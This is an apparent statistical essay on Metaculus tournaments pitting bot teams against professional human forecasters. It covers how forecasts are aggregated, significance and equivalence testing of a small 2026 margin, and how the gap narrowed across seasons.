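For a yes-or-no question, the team forecast is the median of the members' probabilities. With ten members, this is halfway between the fifth and sixth. Suppose ten bots give these probabilities that a central bank will cut interest rates next month:

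5%, 6%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%

The median is 11% and the mean is 20%. If the last bot had misread the question and answered 99%, the mean would have risen to about 24%, but the median would have stayed at 11%. The median's main advantage is that it resists a single bad answer, which is especially useful with programs that sometimes break.

On a multiple-choice question, Metaculus takes the median for each option separately, then rescales the medians so they add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide their probability among three options as 60/30/10, 50/10/40 and 20/35/45. The medians are 50%, 30% and 40%, which add up to 120%. Dividing each by 1.2 gives a team forecast of about 42%, 25% and 33%.

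For numeric questions, Metaculus averages the members' probability curves. If half the team expects a petrol price near $4.10 and the other half expects one near $4.50, the combined curve has two humps, each half as high as the originals. A median of the members' best guesses would fall between the humps, at a price nobody on the team thought likely.

### Why an average beats its average member

Mean and median forecasts can score quite differently on a single question. The table gives log scores, multiplied by 100, for the interest rate example.

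| | Rate cut | No rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the ten members | −196 | −26 |
| Score of the mean forecast, 20% | −161 | −22 |
| Score of the median forecast, 11% | −221 | −12 |

The mean forecast scores better than the average member whichever way the question resolves. This is always true unless all the members agree, in which case the two are equal. It follows from the logarithm being concave, which means that its curve bends downwards and lies below any line that touches it at one point. Let m be the mean of the members' probabilities for the outcome that occurred. The line that touches the curve at m gives, for each member's probability p,

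ln p ≤ ln m + (p − m)/m

Now average both sides over the ten members. The values of p average m, so the last term averages zero, leaving

average of ln p ≤ ln m

The left side is the members' average log score, and the right side is the score of their mean forecast. MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that the same reasoning, known as Jensen's inequality, applies to other concave scores.

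As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out, the mean forecast doesn't have to beat every member. In the example, the bot that said 60% would have scored −51 on a rate cut, far better than the mean's −161. But a mean of ten forecasts is at least a tenth of the highest one, so it can never score more than 230 points below its best member.

Unlike the mean, the median can score worse than the average member. If the rate cut happens, the median of 11% scores 25 points worse than the members' average score, because it doesn't reflect how far above it the four highest forecasts are. But on yes-or-no questions, the median always scores at least as well as half of the team. The mean sometimes doesn't. If there is no cut, the mean forecast of 20% beats only three of the ten members.

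Whether the mean or the median is better depends on how often such events happen. In this example the mean gains 60 points over the median if rates are cut and loses 11 if they are not, so it is better on average when the true chance of a cut is above about 15%. Over many questions the difference may be small. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on a system that forecasts each question ten times, found that the mean and the median performed about equally well, and that both did much better than a single forecast picked at random. However, ten separately built bots may disagree more than ten runs of one system.

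### Bigger teams did worse

Combining forecasts seems to have helped the best bots in Spring. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The four-bot team scored highest, but Metaculus found the results too noisy to tell which size up to ten was best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50.

The decline was similar in summer. The top ten bots scored −0.26, but Wilson found that teams of 30 or more did worse, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. If the Pros forecast 70% on events that happen, that score is equivalent to forecasting about 62%.

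Averaging reduces error more when the forecasts disagree more. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) explains this with a standard result for squared errors. The squared error of a mean forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean. If the central bank does cut rates, the ten members in the example have an average squared error of 0.672 and a spread of 0.032, so the mean forecast has a squared error of 0.640. A new member helps if its forecasts add more to the spread than to the average error.

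If forecasters tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them soon stops helping. A group of n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of r is equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters, according to a formula from survey statistics cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). If r were 0.5, ten bots would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and 274 would be equivalent to 2.0, so the extra 264 would add almost nothing even if they were as good as the first ten.

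A larger team can be worse, not just no better, because the added bots are weaker. Suppose a company announced a merger yesterday, and ten strong bots have read the news and give it a 90% chance of completion. Another twenty bots missed the announcement and give probabilities spread evenly from 40% to 70%. The median of all thirty is about 63%. If the merger goes through, the team scores about 36 points less than the ten strong bots would have scored alone. The median would have moved much less if some of the weak bots had been too high and others too low. But bots that miss the same article usually err in the same direction, and once they are the majority, they determine the median.

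The makeup of the field probably made this worse in Spring. Many of the 173 bots were Metac Bots, some using older models. Eleven used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and the median gave each of these near-copies as much weight as the tournament winner.

However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more to a team than a stronger one that repeats what the team already knows. Metaculus has suggested testing teams of bots with complementary strengths, which might beat a team chosen only by rank.

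Other evidence is less favourable to combining forecasts. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models and people judged the prospects of new business ventures. The best single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better than the top three models combined, all 20 models combined, and every tested mixture of models and people. But it became clear which model was best only after the outcomes were known. Metaculus picked the top Spring bot using separate questions, so its result is a better guide for someone deciding in advance whether to trust one bot or several.

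### Individual rankings

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots together as individuals, by the sum of their peer scores on the questions they share. In Spring, Pros took the first nine places. The table shows some of the results, with the Pros anonymised.

| Rank | Participant | Sum of scores | Average score | 95% interval for the average | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro A | 2,505 | 25.3 | 18.9 to 31.7 | 99 |
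| 9 | Pro I | 2,016 | 20.6 | 13.6 to 27.6 | 98 |
| 10 | GreeneiBot2 | 1,926 | 20.5 | 14.4 to 26.5 | 94 |
| 11 | Preseen-Atlas | 1,871 | 19.3 | 10.2 to 28.4 | 97 |
| 12 | Pro J | 1,840 | 18.6 | 10.5 to 26.6 | 99 |
| 15 | Preseen-Chestnut | 1,644 | 23.2 | 11.2 to 35.1 | 71 |

Nine of the ten Pros outranked every bot, but only because the ranking used total scores rather than averages. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the Pros but ranked 15th because it missed 28 questions. If the ranking had used averages, at most four Pros would have been ahead of every bot. Some of the Pros' advantage therefore came from answering more questions.

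In Summer, only four of the ten Pros outranked every bot, and four bots made the top ten, up from one in Spring. One likely reason is that the bots improved. Another is that the field grew by about 100 bots, so more of them could rank highly by luck.

### Why the teams were closer than their members

The Spring scores allow a rough comparison between the members and the teams. The Pros averaged 22.6 peer points per question. The six bot team members in the individual top 20 averaged about 18 on the questions they answered, and the other four had lower totals and probably lower averages. In a field this large, a difference of one peer point between two participants equals almost exactly one head-to-head point. The average bot team member was therefore at least 4 points behind the average Pro, but the bot team finished only 1.25 points behind the Pro team, so combining forecasts must have helped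 the bots more.

One possible explanation is that the Pros had already combined much of their thinking through discussion before Metaculus took the median. This is a conjecture, but it fits what some of them told Metaculus about their results in the second quarter of 2025. They said that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's forecasting patterns had helped more than AI tools. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reviews earlier research suggesting that seeing other people's predictions can reduce the diversity of opinion in a crowd and make the combined forecast worse.

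*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found that the strongest standard models made closely correlated forecasts on questions from the second quarter of 2025. Perhaps the bots gained more from combining forecasts because they made more one-off mistakes, such as misreading a deadline, which the median removed. Comparing each team's score with its members' average score would show how much each team gained. The spread of the forecasts could help distinguish between these explanations.

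### Luck in the rankings

About a hundred questions are too few to rank hundreds of forecasters correctly. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 yes-or-no questions, scored by squared error. When one forecaster's probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points and another's by 15, the better forecaster beat the other about three times in four.

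With 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate forecasters had more varied scores, and there were so many of them that a few beat the best by luck.

A simpler case shows how this happens. If every event is truly 50–50, a perfect forecaster always says 50%. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has about a 15% chance of beating that forecaster over 100 questions, so about 40 of 274 such guessers would.

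Real tournaments are probably less erratic than this. When Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate, they won more often, though still less often than one might expect. The simulation also assumed independent errors, but real forecasters who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. So the Pros' strong results are unlikely to be pure luck, but the order among them could easily change with another hundred questions. Because the Pros discuss their forecasts, they share some of their luck, so nine Pros at the top of the Spring ranking are weaker evidence than nine independent successes.

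## What a margin of 0.26 points can and cannot show

The bot team's Summer score of −0.26 is an average over the questions it shared with the Pros. If there were the usual 100 or so, the Pros' total lead was about 26 points. A slightly different forecast on one question could have erased that lead. For example, if the Pros give 26% to the outcome that occurs and the bots give it 20%, the bots score 100 × ln(20 ÷ 26), or about −26, on that question.

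### How the test works

Wilson compared the teams with a one-sample t-test in Spring 2026 and probably did so again in Summer. The test takes the bot team's head-to-head score on each question, averages these scores, and compares the average with how much it would be expected to vary by chance.

Suppose there were only five questions, and the bot team scored −30, −10, 0, 10 and 20 on them. The calculation goes as follows.

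1. The average score is −2.
2. The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. The squared distances from −2 add up to 1,480. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of questions, gives 370, and the square root of that is about 19.
3. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. Here it is 19.2 ÷ √5, or 8.6. It estimates how far luck typically moves the average away from its true value.
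4. The t-statistic is the average divided by the standard error, −2 ÷ 8.6, or −0.23.
5. The p-value is the chance of a t-statistic at least that far from zero if the true average is zero. With five questions it is 0.83.

The last step uses the t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution. The fatter tails account for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation. With 100 questions, the two curves are almost the same.

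### Working back to the Summer interval

The same steps in reverse give the standard error for the Summer result. Wilson reported a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about −0.082. Dividing the average of −0.26 by that t-statistic gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 3.1 to 3.3.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, so the derived Summer interval runs from roughly −6.5 to 6. The true difference may be anywhere from a lead of more than 6 points for the Pros to a lead of almost 6 points for the bots.

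A second published figure gives a way to check this. Wilson reported p = 0.784 for the change in the bot team's score from −1.25 in Spring to −0.26 in Summer. That change is 0.99 points, and the p-value implies that it had a standard error of about 3.6. For two separate sets of questions, the squared standard errors add up:

(standard error of the change)² = (Spring standard error)² + (Summer standard error)²

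The published Spring interval implies a standard error of about 1.8. Subtracting the square of 1.8 from the square of 3.6 and taking the square root gives a Summer standard error of about 3.1, close to the first estimate.

The Summer score was nearer zero than the Spring score (−0.26 compared with −1.25) but much less precise, so on its own it was weaker evidence of a close contest. The derived Summer interval contains the whole Spring interval, which ran from −4.87 to 2.37. A true Pro lead of 6 points, for example, is outside the Spring interval but inside the Summer one.

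### Why Summer was less precise

If there were about 100 shared questions, a standard error of 3.2 means the Summer scores had a standard deviation of about 32 points, compared with about 18 in Spring. A smaller set of questions could also produce that standard error, but if the scores varied only as much as in Spring, there would have to be only about 33 questions, a third of the usual number.

A few unusual questions could produce the larger spread. If 98 of the Summer scores varied as much as the Spring scores, and the other two were −197 and +195 (the scores on the 2024 Miami and Alabama questions), the standard deviation would be about 33. Those two scores would nearly cancel in the average, but they would widen the interval by about 80%.

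The Summer figures could also have arisen if the teams disagreed a bit more on many questions. A histogram of the individual scores would show which happened. If two or three questions account for most of the spread, the season's margin depends largely on how those few turned out.

By the same arithmetic, comparisons of the teams by question type would be imprecise. The shared Spring questions comprised 63 binary, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. With that mix and Summer's overall spread, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way for binary questions, 13 for numeric and 24 for multiple-choice. Even a 15-point lead for a bot team on multiple-choice questions could therefore be due to chance.

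### What a hundred questions can detect

The power of a test is the chance that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers often plan for 80% power, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. Summer's standard error was 3.2 points, so the true gap would have to be about 9 points.

The last two columns of the table show how many shared questions are needed for 80% power at smaller gaps. The first of these columns assumes that scores vary as much as in Summer, and the second assumes that they vary as much as in Spring.

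| True gap between the teams | Chance that a season like Summer gives a significant result | Questions needed, Summer's spread | Questions needed, Spring's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 80% | 100 | 35 |
| 5 points | 34% | 320 | 105 |
| 3 points | 15% | 880 | 290 |
| 1 point | 6% | 7,900 | 2,600 |

If the Pros really were 5 points better, Metaculus's test would fail to detect the difference in about two seasons out of three. With a 1-point gap, the test would give a significant result barely more often than the 5% of the time it does when there is no gap.

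The number of questions needed rises so steeply because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number, so halving the detectable gap takes four times as many questions. To detect a true gap of 0.26 points, Metaculus would need about 117,000 questions, which would take nearly 400 years at 300 a year.

A gap of 0.26 points is too small to matter to a client choosing between Pros and a bot, but a gap of 3 to 5 points could matter. When an event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 5 points more than a forecast of about 66.6%. The design was adequate for the first four seasons, when the measured gaps were between 9 and 20 points, but it is poorly suited to a contest this close.

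More shared questions would help, but the Pros have to research each one. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* calls the tournament rankings "season-by-season snapshots" and directs readers to the model leaderboard for a more continuous comparison between the Pros and leading models. Evidence can accumulate there over time, but the leaderboard comparison leaves out the best bots.

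### Winning, showing no difference, and being equal

Three statements about the Summer season are easy to confuse. The first is that the Pros won. This is true even though the margin was small, and it needs no statistical test because it only describes what happened on these questions.

A margin of 0.26 points is weak evidence of which team would win again. If the Pros' true lead were 3 points, the bots would still finish ahead in about one season in six. If the teams were equally good, one would still almost certainly finish ahead, because scores like these hardly ever tie. The phrase "Gap Remains Small" in the title of Wilson's report is true of the gap Metaculus measured, but the true gap could be more than twenty times as large.

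The season also showed no significant difference between the teams, but that result depends on the size of the test as much as on the teams. With only ten shared questions and Summer's spread, even a 20-point lead would not have been significant.

The remaining statement is that the bots and the Pros are equally good, which people often infer from the previous one without noticing. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explained that AI's claimed "parity" with skilled humans on ForecastBench means that the two are "statistically indistinguishable". Alexander cited the same benchmark, along with a Metaculus competition open to humans and bots, for the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", which may well be true but goes further than finding no difference.

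The Summer result favors equality over a large Pro lead, but barely favors it over a small one. Assuming scores vary as the derived standard error implies, an average of −0.26 is about 100 times as likely if the teams are equal as if the Pros are 10 points better, but only about three times as likely as if the Pros are 5 points better. It is only 1.02 times as likely as if the Pros are 1 point better, so the season provides almost no evidence for choosing between equality and a 1-point Pro lead.

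The derived interval also excludes a Pro lead of 8.9 points, the smallest that Metaculus measured in the four seasons before Spring 2026. The best bots were therefore probably closer to the Pros in Summer than any of those earlier scores suggest, though the earlier scores were uncertain too.

### Testing for equality

No test can show that two teams are exactly equal, because a gap could always be too small to detect. Researchers can instead choose a margin within which a gap wouldn't matter, and test whether the true gap is inside it. They should choose the margin before seeing the results, so they aren't tempted to pick one that the data happen to support.

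The usual equivalence test starts from the assumption that the teams differ by at least the margin, whereas an ordinary t-test starts from the assumption that they are equal. If the margin is 3 points, the researcher tests two possibilities, that the bots are at least 3 points worse than the Pros and that they are at least 3 points better. Each one-sided test uses the 5% level, and the teams count as equivalent only if both possibilities are rejected.

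For Summer, the first test uses the distance from −3 to −0.26, which is 2.74 points, or about 0.86 standard errors, and gives a p-value of about 0.20. The second test uses the distance from −0.26 to 3 and gives a p-value of about 0.15. Neither p-value is below 0.05, so the Summer results do not show that the teams are within 3 points of each other.

A quicker way to run the equivalence test is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the chosen margin. The level is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end. For Summer, the interval runs from about −5.5 to 5.0, so the season's data could support equivalence only with a margin of at least 5.5 points either way.

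That is a wide margin for calling forecasters equal. When events are truly 50–50, a forecaster who randomly says 34% or 66% trails a perfect one by about 5.5 points per question. The margin would also cover the 4.51 points by which the best single bot trailed the Pro team in Spring. The Spring team result was further from zero but could support a narrower margin of about 4.3 points.

A margin of 3 points would be easier to defend, but it requires more data. Even if the teams were exactly equal, Metaculus would need about 310 shared questions at Spring's spread, or about 960 at Summer's, for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 3 points. Collecting 960 would take more than three years of seasons. Both the bots and the Pros would have changed by then, so the result would be an average over teams that no longer exist.

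A client considering replacing Pros with a cheaper bot needs to know only how much worse the bot might be, so only the lower limit matters. From the Summer results, this client could conclude with the usual 95% confidence that the bot team was at most about 5.5 points worse. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the client would save and how much it might lose from worse forecasts.

### One-sided and two-sided p-values

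Wilson's Spring report gave p = 0.247 and the Summer report gives p = 0.935, but these are different kinds of p-value, so the increase doesn't show that the evidence of a Pro lead became much weaker.

The Spring figure is one-sided. It is the chance that the Pros would lead by at least 1.25 points if the teams were equal. The Summer figure is two-sided, so it covers a lead of at least 0.26 points for either team. A t-distribution is symmetrical, so a one-sided figure is half the corresponding two-sided one.

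| | Pros' lead | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 0.247 | about 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about 0.47 | 0.935 |

On either basis, the evidence of a Pro lead was weak in Spring and weaker in Summer, partly because Summer's measurement was less precise. A lead of 0.26 points would have had a two-sided p-value of 0.89 with Spring's standard error, and a lead of 1.25 points would have had a p-value of about 0.69 with Summer's. A p-value depends on both the size of a gap and the precision of its measurement, so it is a poor way to track how the gap changes over time.

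A one-sided test made sense when the bots were well behind and the only question was whether the Pros' lead was more than luck. It also has slightly more power. With Summer's standard error, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a Pro lead of about 8 points, while a two-sided test would need a lead of about 9 for the same chance. But under a one-sided test, a bot lead of any size would count only as a failure to show that the Pros were better. Either team could now plausibly be ahead, so the two-sided test is the better choice.

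A researcher must not wait to see who is ahead and then run a one-sided test in that direction. If the teams were equal, this would produce a false positive in about 10% of seasons instead of 5%.

The same confusion can affect comparisons between contests. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of how ForecastBench scores market questions, points out that the Forecasting Research Institute used a one-sided test when it reported p = 0.41 for Cassi, an AI forecaster, against superforecasters. The null hypothesis was equal accuracy, and Cassi was ahead. The two-sided equivalent is about 0.82, not far from Summer's 0.935.

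### Lopsided scores

The t-test works best when scores follow a bell curve. This matters less with 100 questions than with ten, because the average of many scores tends to follow a bell curve even if the individual scores don't. But the log score can produce a few enormous scores, and then more questions may be needed before the average follows a bell curve.

A bot team that gains 2 points on 99% of questions and loses 198 on the other 1% would be exactly level with the Pros in the long run. But about 37% of 100-question seasons would include none of the big losses. In those seasons the bots would win every question by 2 points, so the standard deviation would be zero and a t-test would make their lead look certain. The absence of big losses would both inflate the average and shrink the standard error, so the two errors would reinforce each other.

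Real scores are much less extreme than this. In his Spring report, Wilson found that the distribution of scores leaned only slightly, whereas in earlier seasons it had leaned more noticeably towards large bot losses. But he left out the confidence interval for numeric questions because their scores failed a Shapiro test, which checks whether data fit a bell curve. The larger spread of Summer's scores is a reason to check them for the same problem.

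The Forecasting Research Institute's p-values come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions from the original ones, allowing repeats, and records how much the result varies. This method doesn't assume a bell curve, so it handles unusual distributions better, but it can't account for a rare disaster that never happened in the original set.

Another option is to count wins and ignore the size of the scores. In Spring, the Pros won 64% of the 99 shared questions, or about 63. If each team were equally likely to win any given question, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about 1% of seasons. By this measure the Pros were significantly better, even though the t-test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.49.

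Of the two tests, only the average takes account of how large each win was, so someone who relies on forecasts to avoid rare, expensive surprises should care about the average. Metaculus chose this method at the start of the series and was right to stick to it, because choosing a test after seeing the scores would have let it report whichever result it preferred.

### Related questions

The t-test also treats the questions as independent, but related questions, such as those about mpox, are not. For example, a sudden rise in the oil price could affect the answers to questions about petrol, inflation and interest rates in the same month.

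If the 100 Summer questions fell into 25 groups of four, and the scores within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error would be 4.4 points, about 38% larger than the t-test's estimate of 3.2. The interval would run from about −9 to 8.5 and would no longer exclude the smallest of the early Pro leads.

The actual correlation is probably lower than that. The scores measure the difference between the teams, so related answers don't necessarily produce correlated scores. If the oil price surprised both teams equally, their scores against each other would hardly change.

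Correlation of this kind makes a result look more precise than it is. Accounting for it would widen the interval, which already includes zero, so the result would still not show that the Pros were significantly better in Summer. It would also be harder to claim that the teams were equal, because any margin for equivalence would have to be wider than 5.5 points.

Even if the questions were independent, the interval would account only for chance in which questions were asked and how they resolved. It treats the ten Pros and ten bots as fixed. Another ten Pros might have scored a few points higher or lower on the same questions, and the p-value doesn't account for that. The Summer test compares these particular teams on questions like these, so a broader claim about humans and AI would need results from other forecasters and bots.

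## How the gap changed over six seasons

Metaculus has compared a bot team with a Pro team in six seasons since 2024, and the Pros finished ahead every time. In the table, a negative score means the Pros led.

| Season | Bots in the field | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Was the Pros' lead significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
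| Q1 2025 | 45 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | No |

Metaculus published the first five intervals. The Summer one is the estimate derived above from Wilson's p-value.

Fall 2025 is missing because Metaculus seems to have made no Pro comparison that season, although 134 bots competed. Metaculus's list of analyses for Fall includes only a survey of bot makers and a collection of their advice. In its Spring report, Metaculus treated the second quarter of 2025 as the previous comparison. The largest change in the series therefore appeared after half a year without a measurement, so it could have been sudden or gradual.

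### Four seasons without a trend

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus compared the median forecast of nine bots with that of ten Pros on 113 yes-or-no questions. The Pros led by 11.3 points (p = 0.036). Metaculus later found an error in its calculations and said the bot team should have had ten bots, but this did not materially change the result.

At that time, Metaculus used the bot-only questions to choose the team's size as well as its members. In the fourth quarter, this method produced a team of one bot, pgodzinai, which the software engineer Phil Godzin had built in under 40 hours. It trailed the Pros by 8.9 points on 96 questions.

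Metaculus found that both sides were well calibrated that quarter, meaning that events they rated at 20% happened about 20% of the time. The Pros' advantage was in distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with a difference of 26 points for pgodzinai.

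The bot also got some facts wrong, though this didn't always hurt its score. It valued Nvidia at $1.2 trillion when the true figure was $3.6 trillion, and so gave it a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The Pros had the right figure and gave it a 72% chance. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points on that question.

Metaculus titled this report "Bots Are Closing The Gap", but the improvement from −11.3 to −8.9 was only about a third of its standard error. One reader doubted that the results supported the title, and Metaculus conceded in the comments that it was "a bit dramatic".

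The gap widened in the next two results. Metaculus introduced numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, and the Pros' lead grew to 17.7 points. The report on that quarter was titled "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". In the second quarter the lead was 20.03 points, and each of the ten Pros outranked every bot.

The organisers had expected the bots to gain on the Pros and were surprised to see no clear trend. They pointed out that the true score might have been about −15 throughout. A calculation from the published intervals supports this. The average for the four seasons, weighted by precision, is −14.9. If that had been the true score every season, chance alone would produce results at least this scattered about 30% of the time.

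Metaculus also considered that the gap might really have grown, because of the new question types or because the Pros had improved with practice as a team. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −14.8 on binary questions, −23.2 on numeric and −32.9 on multiple-choice. Counting only the binary questions would have cut the Pros' lead by about 5 points. It would still have been a little larger than in 2024, but the difference would have been well within the noise.

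The bots could have improved without closing the gap if the Pros were improving too. A Metac Bot running GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in the first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If its accuracy stayed constant, the rest of the field must have improved. But Metaculus changed the bot's search service and adjusted its prompt during that time, and the model's ageing training data would have lowered its rank anyway. Another Metac Bot, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a more erratic record of 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th. Metaculus called these rankings weak evidence of progress, which seems right.

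### What happened in Spring 2026

In Spring 2026, the bot team finished 1.25 points behind the professional forecasters, compared with about 30 points if the linear trend in the first four scores had continued.

The Pros won 64% of the shared questions, but typically by smaller margins than the bots did when they won. If the Pros gained an average of 10 points per win, the bots must have gained about 14.

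The bots improved on all three question types. The numbers in brackets are the questions of each type.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) | +12.3 |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (27) | +26.7 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) | +27.9 |

Scores on binary questions improved least, but these questions were the most common type, so they account for about 8 points of the overall rise of 18.8. Numeric questions account for about 7 and multiple-choice for between 2 and 3. The remaining point or so comes from Spring's smaller share of multiple-choice questions, the type on which the bots did worst. Spring had only nine multiple-choice questions, so the multiple-choice row of the table could look very different in another season.

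Some of the improvement on numeric questions may come from fixing faults that had little to do with forecasting skill. Three of the ten bots on the team in the second quarter of 2025 were Metac Bots, whose prompt at the time left out the ends of a question's range, and no Metac Bot made the Spring team. A bug in widely used code also affected multiple-choice forecasts in the earlier season, though Metaculus relaunched the eight questions involved.

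The two teams also disagreed less. The published intervals imply that the standard deviation of the scores fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in Spring. The bots' forecasts seem to have moved closer to the Pros' on most questions, because if the bots had only replaced large losses with large wins, the average would have risen but the spread would have stayed wide.

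### Which changes are larger than chance

The rise from −20.03 to −1.25 is 18.78 points, or about four standard errors. The standard error, about 4.7 points, combines the uncertainty of the two seasons in the same way as before. If the true gap had stayed the same, a change at least that large in either direction would happen about once in ten thousand comparisons.

That test is slightly unfair because it starts from the lowest score, which was probably low partly through bad luck. The average for the first four seasons, −14.9, is a better starting point. The rise from there is smaller, at 13.7 points, but a four-season average is more precise than a single season's score, so the rise is about 4.4 standard errors. The choice of starting point has little effect on the evidence that the bots improved, but it does change the estimate of how much.

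Wilson reported p = 0.784 for the 0.99-point change from Spring to Summer, and the implied interval for the true change runs from about −6 to +8 points. The data are just as compatible with the Pros having pulled further ahead over the summer. Another 0.99-point rise would put the bots ahead in the season that began in September.

The two 2026 results are close enough that it makes sense to pool them. Weighting them by precision, which counts Spring about three times as much as Summer, gives a combined score of about −1.0, with an interval of roughly −4 to +2. This score is calculated from the published figures. Weighting the seasons equally gives −0.8 and a slightly wider interval.

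The pooled result gives a more precise estimate of the gap than either season alone. By the equivalence test described earlier, it would support the claim that the teams were within 4 points of each other in 2026, but not within 3. However, pooling assumes that the true gap was about the same in both seasons, and the teams' members may have changed between seasons.

### What could have caused the jump

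Newer language models probably account for a good part of the rise. Comparing Metac Bots gives a rough estimate of the newer models' effect, because these bots share a prompt. In Spring, the bot running OpenAI's o3, the best model in the second quarter of 2025, averaged 8.46 points against the other Metac Bots, while the new leader, running GPT-5.1, averaged 11.32. So about nine months of new models raised a simple bot's score by only about 3 points, and some of that gain may reflect o3's ageing training data.

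The custom bots had more to gain from better models because many were not using the best ones available in the second quarter of 2025, when most makers avoided o3 because of its cost. In Spring, the ten highest-placed makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus estimated in May 2026 that the best models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, which would come to about 8 points over nine months. An estimate of 3 to 8 points for the gain from better models seems reasonable.

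Better scaffolds probably account for much of the rest. In the second quarter of 2025, the best simple Metac Bot came 2nd of 96, so only one custom bot beat a 30-line prompt with a good model. The best simple bot came 14th of 134 in Fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in Spring 2026, about a tenth of the way down the table both times. Custom bots had apparently pulled ahead by Fall, the season with no Pro comparison. Metaculus concluded from its Fall survey that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference once everyone is using the best models.

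The field also grew from 96 bots to 173 and then 274, and the best ten bots from a larger field should be more skilled. Suppose the bots' true skill follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and Metaculus picks the best ten perfectly. Going from 96 bots to 173 would raise the average skill of those ten by about 3 points, and going to 274 would add about 2 more. The real effect was probably smaller, because luck affects which bots are picked and many entries were Metac Bots too weak to make the team.

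Changes in the rules don't explain the jump well. Metaculus chose the bot team the same way in the second quarter of 2025 and in Spring 2026. In Spring it gave the Pros three days per question instead of two and cut the bots' time from two hours to an hour and a half, both of which should have helped the Pros, if anything.

The rule changes matter more for the 2024 scores. The fourth-quarter bot team was a single bot, and Metaculus had deliberately given the Pros slightly harder, more uncertain questions than those only the bots answered. By the second quarter of 2025, it was choosing the Pros' questions at random. The first two results are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones, and the change in method could explain a difference of a few points between 2024 and 2025.

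A change in the Pros is harder to rule out. A team of ten could have been weaker in 2026 than in 2025 because of who was on it. The Pros' own use of AI may also have brought their forecasts closer to the bots'. But a decline of 14 or more points is hard to believe for forecasters with such long track records, and there were clear reasons for the bots to improve. Most of the jump probably comes from real progress in models and the software around them.

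### Where the projections pointed

Metaculus also tracks progress through its model leaderboard, which has been less favourable to AI than the team comparison. In June 2026 the top model was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 19.54, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.04 and GPT-5.1 at 16.07. Two higher scores, 36.00 and 22.38, appear to be those of the Pros and the community prediction. If so, the best model was about 3 points behind the community prediction and 16 behind the Pros.

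Metaculus plots these scores against the models' release dates and fits a trend to the models that set new records. As of May 2026, extending that trend in a straight line had models matching the Pros around June 2027. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, trailed the Pros by 16.5 points, and closing that gap at 0.9 points a month would take about 18 months.

A model good enough to match the Pros is projected to be released in June 2027. The leaderboard could confirm the match only after enough of that model's questions had resolved. The human baselines can also change, because Metaculus calculates them as running averages over all the questions that both humans and bots have forecast.

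The Forecasting Research Institute made a similar projection for its own benchmark, ForecastBench, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend, the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

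De Neufville reported that the institute announced probable parity in July 2026, four months before the central date and well inside the interval. But the October line tracked models that the institute had run itself, while the July announcement was about AI agents. This difference in systems may partly explain why parity came early.

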